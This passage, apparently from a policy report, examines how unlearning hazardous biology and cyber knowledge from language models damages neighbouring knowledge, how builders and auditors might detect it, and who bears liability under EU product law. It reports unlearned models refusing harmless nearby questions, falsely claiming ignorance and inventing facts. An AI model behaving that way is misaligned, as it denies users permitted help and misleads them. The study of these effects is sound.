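A model can also do worse on a harmless question when other text in the prompt is close to the removed material. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, not far above guessing, and the accuracy of a variant called RMU-LAT fell from 57.5% to 24.6%. In one example, both models could name the pigment that makes plants green, but after a preface with words such as "biosecurity", the RMU model wrote "This is a saaaa".

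An extra question might distract any model, but distraction probably explains no more than half of the 27-point drop with RMU, because a model unlearned with Ling and colleagues' own method lost only 13.6 points with the same prefix. This is a problem for the hospital laboratory company if its model was unlearned with RMU. Its search tool fills the prompt with pages about pathogens, so even a question about an incubator's temperature could appear alongside text that the developer trained the model to scramble.

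### Methods meant to protect neighbouring knowledge

Since the loss is greatest nearby, a developer could give nearby examples more weight in the retain set. Xu and colleagues rank the retain examples by their distance from the forget set and sample the K closest more often:

$$w(x)=1+\beta\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}(x)}{K}\right)$$

The weight β sets how much extra attention the closest example gets. Adding this step to the method raised the neighbour score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting stayed about the same. Both scores were still well below the original model's 87.6. The step also can't protect facts missing from the retain set.

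Ling and colleagues' method, RA², moves hazardous activations towards a weighted average of the nearest activations from harmless text, rather than towards a random point as RMU does, so that the later layers still receive something they can process. At a similar level of forgetting, the RA² model scored 43.0% on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, while the RMU model scored 29.4%. Their ordinary MMLU scores were almost the same. A possible drawback is that a model steered towards nearby harmless material may answer fluently where the RMU model would produce obvious nonsense.

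Other methods restrict the weight change. Sondej and Yang's CIR finds the directions that activations and error signals share across many texts and removes them before computing the change, so the change is mostly specific to the unwanted fact. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Two other methods achieved almost nothing under that limit, so Sondej and Yang allowed them a 3% rise, and CIR still left much less hazardous knowledge for later training to restore. They also found that forgetting before the 0.1% point tended to last, while later training could usually undo any forgetting after it. A visible loss of ordinary ability may therefore be a sign that the removal is fragile. But loss on Wikipedia text is a very broad measure that could miss damage to a model's knowledge of microbiology, and the experiment removed the answers to fewer than 150 biology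 questions, far fewer than it would take to cover the whole subject.

Ronchetti designed a method specifically for dual-use subjects, in which the same knowledge serves defenders and attackers. It starts from pairs of questions in one field, one harmless and one hazardous. The directions V that account for most of the model's activity on the harmless questions are then off limits. For any activation h that lies entirely within those directions, the permitted change ΔW has no effect:

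$$\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top})\,h=0$$

In the layers that Ronchetti changed, about 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the harmless activity, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with the trained version of the method at that setting.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
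| Qwen 3.5 4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Three models kept both their general and their hazardous knowledge. Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, but its general-knowledge score also fell by 20 points. Protecting more of the harmless activity raised its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 43.3%, but also raised its hazardous-knowledge score to 33.3%.

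The method did change how some models responded. Qwen's compliance with hazardous requests, for example, fell from 22.5% to 3.9%. But Ronchetti accepts that the method mostly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts, so for a certificate it is closer to refusal training than to removing the capability. The paper also reports at least 99.6% "accuracy" on the paired harmless questions, but this measures only whether the model answered, so a wrong answer, such as recommending the open bench for *Brucella*, would count as accurate.

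Restricting the change can also help when the target is a skill. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes removing part of Qwen3 1.7B's mathematical reasoning. Unlearning that changed all the weights lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, by about 11 points. A restricted update raised that score by 2 points from the original and reduced accuracy on the targeted problems from 41% to 32%. However, it also lowered the model's score by 8.5 points on similar mathematics that it was supposed to keep.

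### How much of the change is damage

A model that had never seen the hazardous papers would also know less about neighbouring subjects, so the unlearning method should not be blamed for that part of the loss. Dolgova and Stich therefore count as collateral only the loss that retraining without the forget set would have avoided. Retraining a large commercial model for this comparison would be very expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close to such a comparison on a smaller scale. Those models showed no loss in unrelated abilities, which suggests that the damage unlearning does to such abilities is mostly avoidable. The result is little evidence about closely related abilities.

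In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) make the comparison for records that a developer added by fine-tuning, where retraining is affordable. They express the change in the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on any set of texts P as a fraction of what retraining does to the forget set $D_f$:

$$\text{TSF}(P)=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearned}}(P)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(P)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{retrained}}(D_f)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(D_f)}$$

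To pass, an unlearning method must bring this fraction to at least 0.5 on the forget set and keep it within 0.2 of zero on the retain set. The model must also predict retained and fresh text almost as well as before, and must no longer treat the deleted records as familiar. Gulati and Wunder also measure how much models change without any deletion, by repeating the original fine-tuning with different random choices and by running a routine update on 200 new records. None of the three types of unlearning they tried passed in the setting where the whole test was valid. Some models would have passed a check on the deleted records alone, because the unlearning had badly damaged the rest of what they had learned. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the thresholds themselves.

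The title of *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) could be taken to mean that much of the reported loss is harmless. The paper deals with a narrower problem, which arises when a developer trains an unlearned model to resist relearning. To limit side effects, such training usually penalises the model for departing from its earlier answers on the retain set. But fine-tuning is supposed to change some answers, so the penalty also discourages useful learning. Li, Tao and colleagues apply the same simulated fine-tuning update Δ to the model in training, θ, and to a frozen copy of the unlearned model, $\theta_0$. They then penalise only the difference between the two:

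$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0+\Delta}\,\|\,p_{\theta+\Delta}\big)\big]$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. Any change that the update makes to both models cancels out, leaving the effect of the added defence.

This comparison can't show how much of the damage from unlearning is real, because the frozen copy has already been through the unlearning. Whatever the unlearning destroyed is missing from both models, so it cancels out too. The paper doesn't report what share of the apparent damage remains after allowing for ordinary change. Matching the updates preserved about as much knowledge as the older kind of penalty, but it improved the ability to learn new tasks. In four settings with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, accuracy on a news-sorting task after fine-tuning was 5 to 6 points higher.

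In the experiments, unlearning also made the model worse at learning a new task, a loss that tests of existing knowledge can't detect. After fine-tuning on the news task, the original Llama 3.2 3B sorted 86.7% of articles correctly. The version unlearned with RMU reached 79.7% after the same training, and adding the new defence raised this to 84.0%. The hospital laboratory company's model might likewise learn the manuals less well than the original would have, and the company might mistakenly attribute this to the manuals.

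### What users see

The easiest failure to handle in a damaged model is a plain "I don't know", because the technician loses some time but can ask a supervisor. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) lists false claims of ignorance, invented facts, repeated rare tokens and inconsistent answers among the faults of unlearned models when people ask about the forget set. Inconsistency is a problem for a builder because one correct answer during testing doesn't show that the next user will get one.

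Confident wrong answers are the most dangerous in a laboratory because nothing in the text warns the reader. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that models treated with older unlearning methods often replaced correct details with generic or invented ones, even on questions they should still have answered. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that false answers may also come from earlier fine-tuning, and that a model that had never seen the material might invent something too. Those other causes make little difference to a company whose customers have received wrong advice.

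Incoherent output looks worse than a plausible wrong answer but is probably safer. *BLADE* (2026) defends a method that sometimes produces meaningless tokens when asked about removed knowledge, arguing that a plausible wrong answer can mislead people and obvious nonsense can't. Software can replace such output with a standard "I don't know". The argument is sound for questions about weapons. If the model answers an ordinary virology question with nonsense, nobody is directly harmed, but the product is useless for that question and hospital staff will soon stop trusting it.

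Models may also refuse harmless questions because they resemble forbidden ones. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested this on 400 questions close to the forgotten topics, each in ten wordings. The model refused in 3.4% of cases and repeated fragments of a refusal in another 0.8%. The combined rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions about the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The model had seen these questions in training as examples of what to keep, so it may well refuse more often on similar questions it hadn't seen. A refusal rarely misleads anyone, but an assistant that refused one in eleven questions about pathogens would be hard to sell to a microbiology laboratory.

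### Small models and large ones

The experiments on neighbouring knowledge described here used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly because researchers can download them, change them cheaply and compare them with the originals. The largest model in the original RMU work was Yi-34B. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, but this is weak evidence that it kept neighbouring knowledge, since MMLU failed to detect the gaps in Zephyr-7B's knowledge.

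These results are not a reliable guide to the largest production models. A larger model may store related facts more separately, so that removing one disturbs the others less. But if it is better at inferring missing facts, as critics of unlearning expect, a developer might have to remove more of the surrounding knowledge. Developers that use unlearning in production could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how well their models answer questions about related topics before and after unlearning.

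The uncertainty about large models matters less to the hospital laboratory company, because a model that runs in 4 bits on a modest hospital server is likely to be much closer in size to Zephyr-7B than to a frontier system. If the model's developer used RMU with an ordinary retain set, the company should expect gaps in the model's knowledge of microbiology.

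## Who can find the collateral loss before it does harm

The hospital laboratory company can expect gaps in its model's knowledge of microbiology, but it doesn't know where they are. To find one before a technician does, somebody has to ask the unlearned model a question it gets wrong and recognise the error. To show that the removal caused the error, they also have to know that the original model would have answered correctly. No single company is well placed to do all of this.

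### What each party can see

| | Developer | Builder | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before removal | Yes | No | If the developer agrees |
| Forget set and retain set | Yes | No | If the developer agrees |
| Released open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, compressed model with its search tool | No | Yes | If the builder agrees |
| Questions that users really ask | Rarely | Yes | If the builder agrees |
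| Complaints after the sale | Only if someone passes them on | Yes | Rarely |

Researchers such as Ko and colleagues could measure knowledge holes because they had each model from before and after unlearning, and the originals were open models. A developer that removes weapons knowledge because it considers the knowledge dangerous is very unlikely to publish the original model, so companies building on the unlearned version can't make the same comparison.

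The developer can cheaply test for collateral loss on its own computers. But it will have difficulty choosing the questions, because a general model has hundreds of uses and few of the developer's staff will know, for example, when a technician needs a safety cabinet.

### Predicting the damage before removal

*PreUnlearn* tries to show developers which subjects are at risk before they unlearn anything. The paper divides the effect of unlearning into three layers: the forget set, other text on the same subject, and text on different subjects. To measure them, the researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions.

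Their main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama, average perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other text about the same subject and 2.4-fold on other subjects. For this model and method only, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects, so the loss on unrelated subjects was nearly a third of the intended loss. NPO and UNDIAL had much smaller effects, raising perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

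The quantity to predict is how much of the damage spreads from a forget set f to some other set of texts e:

$$\rho=\frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

A value of 0 means no damage on the other texts, 1 means as much damage as on the forget set, and anything above 1 means more. The Llama averages would give about 0.81 for texts on the same subject and 0.54 for texts on other subjects.

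The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as their length, vocabulary and variety, and does not need an unlearned model. A small language model converts each passage into a list of 384 numbers, and the average of these lists gives the centre of each set. The distance between the two centres predicted damage much better than any other feature, and the damage was smaller when the centres were farther apart. Unlearning did more damage elsewhere when the forget set had longer passages or many closely similar ones.

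The researchers tested three types of predictor on ten subjects. They set one subject aside completely, then trained each type on eight of the other nine and predicted the ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been predicted. The table shows how the type that did best on those nine subjects did on the one set aside. The scores are R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

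| Model and method | Nine subjects in turn | Subject kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The predictions held up well for UNDIAL but much less well for gradient ascent. On Qwen, a second type of predictor that had done just as well on the nine subjects dropped to 0.26, while the one that had done worst on them scored highest, at 0.75. A developer could not have known in advance which to trust. The right-hand column is also weak evidence because it comes from a single subject.

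The ranking figures in *PreUnlearn* are hard to reconcile. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage for UNDIAL on both models, but elsewhere gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama under what it describes as the same test. In the second set of results, the distance between the centres alone did as well for UNDIAL as all 80 features together, though the full set was clearly better for the other two methods. If the lower figures are right, the ranking is good enough for deciding what to test first, but not much more. The paper recommends it mainly for that purpose, and for adding retain text near vulnerable subjects or rejecting a risky forget set.

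The researchers didn't test RMU, which may spread damage differently, and they used encyclopedia passages. Each prediction also covers a whole set of texts rather than a single fact, so it might flag microbiology but couldn't flag the advice on *Brucella*. The builder can't run the predictor without the forget set, and training the predictor took 100 unlearning runs for each model and method. A developer could still ask builders for sample questions and check how close they are to the material it plans to remove.

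### How many questions the builder needs

Suppose the laboratory company wants to know whether the removal lowered accuracy on questions about handling cultures from 90% to 85%, which would mean half as many wrong answers again. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If each model answers its own set of questions, each set needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times0.10+0.85\times0.15)}{(0.90-0.85)^2}\approx 680$$

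The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With only 100 questions per model, the company could reliably detect only falls of about 15 points or more. Detecting the 2.9-point loss on unrelated subjects in *PreUnlearn* would take more than 4,500 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions usually takes fewer, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Let b be the share of questions that only the original model gets right, and c the share that only the unlearned model gets right. Then

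$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\left[\,b+c-(b-c)^2\,\right]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If b is 7% and c is 2%, the company needs about 275 questions. If the two models' right and wrong answers were unrelated, it would again need 680.

As with MMLU, an average can hide a loss concentrated in one place. If a test has 680 questions spread evenly over 20 organisms, and a model loses everything it knew about one of them, its overall score falls from 90% to 85.5%. That looks like a mild general decline until someone breaks the results down by organism. But 20 comparisons at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average, so the company should use new questions to retest any organism whose score appears to have dropped. Where a wrong answer could lead to someone being infected, a single one is reason enough to investigate, whatever the average.

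These calculations assume that somebody has the original model's answers. Without them, the company knows only that its assistant gets 85% right, give or take 2.7 points with 680 questions. That is enough to decide whether to sell the assistant, but not to tell whether the removal, the compression or the fine-tuning caused the errors, or whether the original model was no better. Another model of similar size is a poor substitute for the original because its training data was different. The missing baseline therefore matters most when the company wants the fault repaired or wants somebody else to pay for it.

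### Failures that appear only in combination

A developer with both models and the builder's questions could still miss a failure that occurs only when the builder's search tool is also in use. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call the way components of an AI system affect one another a "cascade." In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Testing the language model alone would reveal nothing wrong, and testing the whole chatbot would reveal the bad outcome but not its cause.

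Neumann and Singh want auditors to add to their existing tests by tracing how data changes as it passes between components. They expect this to become harder with AI agents, which may choose their tools while they work, so nobody can list the combinations of tools in advance. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but it fits well with Ling and colleagues' results with RMU, in which the unlearned model answered ordinary questions normally until hazardous text appeared in the same prompt.

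The laboratory company can look for such failures by switching its own changes on and off. Fine-tuning, compression and the search tool give eight versions of the assistant, and 275 questions for each would mean 2,200 answers to grade. But the company can't switch off the removal. To measure how the removal and the search tool interact, someone needs the accuracy A of four versions:

$$I=\left(A_{\text{unlearned, search}}-A_{\text{original, search}}\right)-\left(A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{original}}\right)$$

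Suppose the original model scores 90% alone and 92% with the search tool, while the unlearned model scores 88% alone and 72% with it. The removal lowers the score by 2 points without the search tool and by 20 with it, so I is −18. The company can measure only the 88% and the 72%. It would see its assistant get worse when the search tool is on, and would probably spend weeks trying to repair the tool even though it works.

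### What developers disclose

A builder may not find the missing comparison in the developer's documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their leading models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 index kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged, so stricter criteria may explain part of the fall.

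The index has no separate category for unlearning, which would presumably count as a mitigation applied after the main training. Eight of the 13 companies listed such mitigations, and five explained which risk each was meant to reduce. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well theirs worked, and no company released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat those evaluations. One indicator covers the impact of mitigations, but none specifically covers the loss of useful knowledge, so even a good score might not help the laboratory company.

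Companies that released their models' weights were not always open about other things. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models many companies build on, averaged 30 on the index, and Alibaba and Meta scored zero on mitigations. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and three others had no published versioning protocol, which makes it harder for a builder to tell whether a test result applies to the model it downloaded. But IBM also released its model's weights and scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the secrecy is each company's choice rather than forced on all of them by the market.

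Companies are also cooperating less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, and practices may have changed since, but there seems to be no later edition. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, still treated the 2025 results as current in October 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that there is no framework for handling this trade-off, so even a willing developer has no standard way to report the loss.

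### Sharing the evidence without the forget set

Developers have one good reason not to publish everything. Even if every paper in a forget set for bioweapons is public, the selection would direct an attacker to the ones that an expert thought worth removing. Neumann and Singh describe a similar problem with safety instructions, which attackers can study to find ways around them, and suggest selective and controlled disclosure.

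The developer could name the affected topics instead. "This model may be unreliable on the handling of dangerous bacteria" reveals little that an attacker couldn't guess, takes almost no effort to publish and reaches every builder, including those the developer has never heard of. With that warning, the laboratory company would have known where to concentrate its 680 questions. The warning has to be more specific than "biology", which is too broad to act on, but a list of individual techniques would start to resemble the forget set. The developer may also overlook topics that only the model treats as close to the removed material. A predictor like the one in *PreUnlearn* could help find these, provided that the developer publishes only rough bands of risk, because exact distances might help outsiders work out what the forget set contains.

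A company in a named field would do better to have the developer run its questions on both the original and the released model. The company sends the questions and a marking scheme, and the developer returns paired results. This supplies the missing baseline and keeps both the forget set and the original weights private. Generating the answers takes little compute, but grading them may take a lot of time. At two minutes an answer, a microbiologist would need about 18 hours to grade both models' answers to 275 questions.

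An attacker could pose as a builder and use the service to get dangerous answers from the original model, or to map what the developer removed. The developer would need to screen the questions, check who its customers are, and return only grades for groups of questions when the subject is sensitive. The builder, like an auditor, also risks the developer training its next model on the questions. The results cover the released model, not the builder's assistant. To learn whether the removal interacts badly with the search tool, the builder would have to send the retrieved pages along with each question. To learn the effects of fine-tuning, it would have to send the manuals too.

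Both arrangements depend on the developer's honesty. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could read the forget set, question both models and publish only its conclusions. It could also check that the list of topics is complete and that the developer ran the builder's questions on the right versions. Using such an auditor would be a considerable change, since only five of the 13 companies in the index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. It would also be expensive, even at the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, and every additional person who sees the forget set could leak it. An auditor can't learn the needs of several hundred products, so it would do more good by checking the developer's topic list once for everyone and leaving each builder to send in its own questions.

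## Who pays under European Union law

Suppose nobody found the gap in time, and the technician followed the assistant's advice, worked on the open bench and caught brucellosis. In the EU, she could probably claim compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, once her country has turned it into national law. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The technician would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

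The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The text originally said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.) Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. The hospital laboratory case could fall under both. If the developer released its model in the summer of 2026 and the company began selling the assistant the following spring, the new rules would apply to the company and the old ones perhaps to the developer. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after 8 December 2026 may bring an older product under the new rules.

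### Software, models and bad advice

The Directive counts software as a product. Its preamble includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's own machine or over the internet. The assistant is therefore a product, and the company that sells it is the manufacturer. The model's position is less clear, because the Directive never mentions model weights, and a file of weights does nothing until other software runs it. But the Directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product. The model fits that definition well, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product.

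Both companies might argue that a sentence on a screen harmed the technician, and that information isn't a product. The Directive excludes the content of e-books and media files. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that inaccurate advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a skin reaction. An AI assistant is different because its software composes the advice as it runs. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. These points probably answer the companies' argument, but the rules are too new for a court to have confirmed this.

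### Who is liable to the technician

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider foreseeable use, how the manufacturer presented the product and the needs of its intended users. An assistant for microbiology laboratories that recommends handling suspected *Brucella* on the open bench would be hard to defend. A notice that its answers may contain errors wouldn't be enough, because under the Directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

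Whether the model is defective is less certain. People can expect less of a general model than of a laboratory assistant, and the developer's certificate may be true. The technician's lawyer would emphasise that the developer presented the removal as a safety feature and that the certificate didn't mention any damage to neighbouring knowledge. The original model's correct answer would be useful evidence but might not decide the matter, since a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

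The builder is liable to the technician either way, because a manufacturer is responsible for defective components it builds into its product. If the developer is liable too, the technician can recover the full amount from either company. If the developer is outside the EU, she may also be able to claim from its importer or authorised representative. An insurer that has already paid her can bring the claim in her place.

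The companies can't reduce what they owe her by showing that the hospital trained her badly, but a court may reduce it if she was negligent herself. The builder would probably argue that a trained technician should have known to use a safety cabinet.

### What fine-tuning and compression change

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold for substantial modification, the Directive requires two conditions. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or raise the risk. Fine-tuning a model on laboratory manuals may well meet the second condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the first, because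 a developer that publishes a model's weights expects people to fine-tune them.

This matters little to the hospital laboratory company, which is already the manufacturer of the assistant, but more to a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model and passes it on. Such a company escapes liability if it proves that the damage relates to a part it didn't affect. A company that replaced a machine's motor could use this defence, but fine-tuning and 4-bit compression can change weights throughout a model, so there may be no unaffected part.

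The developer's liability depends on what counts as within its control. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and the Directive's definition of control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to". Apache 2.0 expressly permits anyone to modify the model. Read literally, the definition could therefore make the developer of an open-weight model responsible for other companies' changes to it. A court may well reject that reading, because the developer can't inspect or reverse those changes.

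### Getting the evidence

If the technician can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. Under the Directive, this can include new documents that the defendant compiles from information it already holds. She could ask the developer for the forget set, its test results and any comparison of the model before and after removal. If the developer never made that comparison, she probably can't force it to make one, because that would require new tests. If a defendant doesn't disclose the evidence it is required to, the court will presume that its product was defective.

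This helps her less if she sues only the builder, because the builder has never seen the forget set. Germany has partly closed this gap. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. But third parties may refuse to reveal their own trade secrets, and refusing doesn't create a presumption of defect. The German act also lets a court appoint an expert to assess whether material such as source code or training data should stay confidential. At first, only the other side's lawyers see this evidence. This would suit a forget set on bioweapons, which shouldn't circulate even among the companies in the case.

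If the evidence is still too complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the technician shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The court also presumes the causal link where a proven defect typically causes that kind of injury, as unsafe handling advice might cause an infection. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

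The presumptions may not help the builder recover its money from the developer, because national law governs that claim. The builder could lose to the technician on a presumption and then fail to prove, against the developer, that the removal caused the error.

### The defence that nobody could have known

The Directive gives a developer a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that the defect could not be discovered. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer itself knew. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to the 1985 rules in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in that case, reasoned that a manufacturer could fairly be expected to know of a study in an international English-language journal, but not one published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

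The research on collateral loss is easily accessible by this standard. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that unlearning damaged knowledge of introductory virology, and in 2025, Ko and colleagues published a method of searching for knowledge holes. Both papers are in English and appeared before the new rules applied to any product. A developer could still argue that they show only a general risk, and that nobody could have predicted the wrong answer about *Brucella* because each unlearning run damages different parts of a model's knowledge. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as specific to the product and the defect, which partly supports this argument.

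But a defect can be discoverable even if nobody could have predicted it. The developer had both models and could have asked each about *Brucella*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a strict view in 1995, after a reusable mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The bottler argued that no inspection could find every hairline crack. The court rejected the defence because the danger was well known. On that reasoning, a developer that knows removal can leave gaps is liable for any it fails to find.

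The defence is more plausible for a new removal method, or for a model much larger than those in the published experiments. It would be weak for a hospital assistant built on a small model treated with RMU. The builder also has to keep up with research after the sale, because the relevant period can last as long as the builder can still update the assistant.

Countries may restrict this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

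### The defence that the integration was at fault

A component maker isn't liable if it proves the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer would blame the manuals, the 4-bit format or the search tool. Whether it succeeds depends on what caused the wrong answer.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Builder's liability to the technician | Developer's liability to the technician |
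|---|---|---|
| The original model never had the correct information | Liable | Uncertain, since a gap in a general model may not be a defect |
| The removal damaged the model's knowledge | Liable | Probably liable, if the court considers the model defective |
| Compression garbled the answer | Liable | Probably not, unless the developer supplied the 4-bit version |
| The search tool retrieved a bad page | Liable | Probably not |

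The case is hardest when the removal and the search tool cause the failure together, as Ling and colleagues' results with RMU suggest they could. The developer could argue in its defence that the builder chose to add the search tool. But the Directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one in question, and builders routinely connect models to search tools. The defence should probably fail if the original model would have answered correctly with the same tool and pages.

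The developer can test this by applying the builder's fine-tuning, compression and search tool to the original model and asking the question again. If that version also recommends the open bench, the removal probably wasn't the cause. The developer has to prove this defence, so if it never runs the test, it may have little evidence to give the court.

### Free software outside commerce

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes an unlearned model for research would normally be exempt, as would most non-profit organisations. If a company then builds such a model into a product and sells it, the company, not the model's makers, is liable for defects in the model and would have to bear the whole loss.

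A large developer that gives its weights away has a weaker claim to the free-software exemption. Supply free of charge can still be commercial, and a company may release an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services or make its tools the industry standard. The preamble's passage on free software gives two examples of commercial supply, for a price and in return for certain uses of personal data. A more general passage also counts products given away in a sponsoring campaign or made for a publicly funded service, because such supply still has an economic or business character. Releasing a model to promote paid services looks similar to a sponsoring campaign, but a court would have to decide whether such indirect benefits are enough. The exemption also depends on the licence, because it covers software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute.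 An open-weight licence that forbids some uses may not qualify, and even under Apache 2.0 it's debatable whether weights without the training data or training code do.

A developer might also argue that the law required it to remove the knowledge. The Directive excuses defects caused by complying with legal requirements, but only if the law left the developer no safer way to comply. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require them to use unlearning.

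### Recourse and contracts between the companies

A company that has compensated the technician can recover some or all of the money from another liable company, a right known as recourse. The Directive grants this right but leaves the details to national law. If the builder paid her €80,000 and a court held the developer responsible for 70% of the harm, the builder could recover €56,000.

No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, so the "as is" clause in the developer's licence can't be used against the technician. But the clause may stop the builder from seeking recourse against the developer. The Directive expressly allows a manufacturer to give up recourse against a small software maker, broadly one with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. It has no equivalent rule for larger developers, so whether their disclaimers block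 recourse depends on national contract law. Some countries, including Germany, restrict unfair standard terms even between businesses.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Individuals cannot claim for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without any of these harms.

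The hospital and the laboratory company therefore can't use it for their own losses. Closing the hospital's laboratory for two weeks and sending samples elsewhere is an economic loss, as are the company's refunds, the cost of a replacement model and the contracts it loses when customers hear about the infection. These losses could easily exceed the technician's compensation. To recover them, the companies would need a contract or a claim under ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault. A builder that relies on a certificate of removal should therefore ask for a written warranty that also covers damage to the model's knowledge of the builder's field.

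The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The directive would have covered companies as well as individuals. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) dates the Commission's formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025. National law still governs fault-based claims.

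### How far the member states have got

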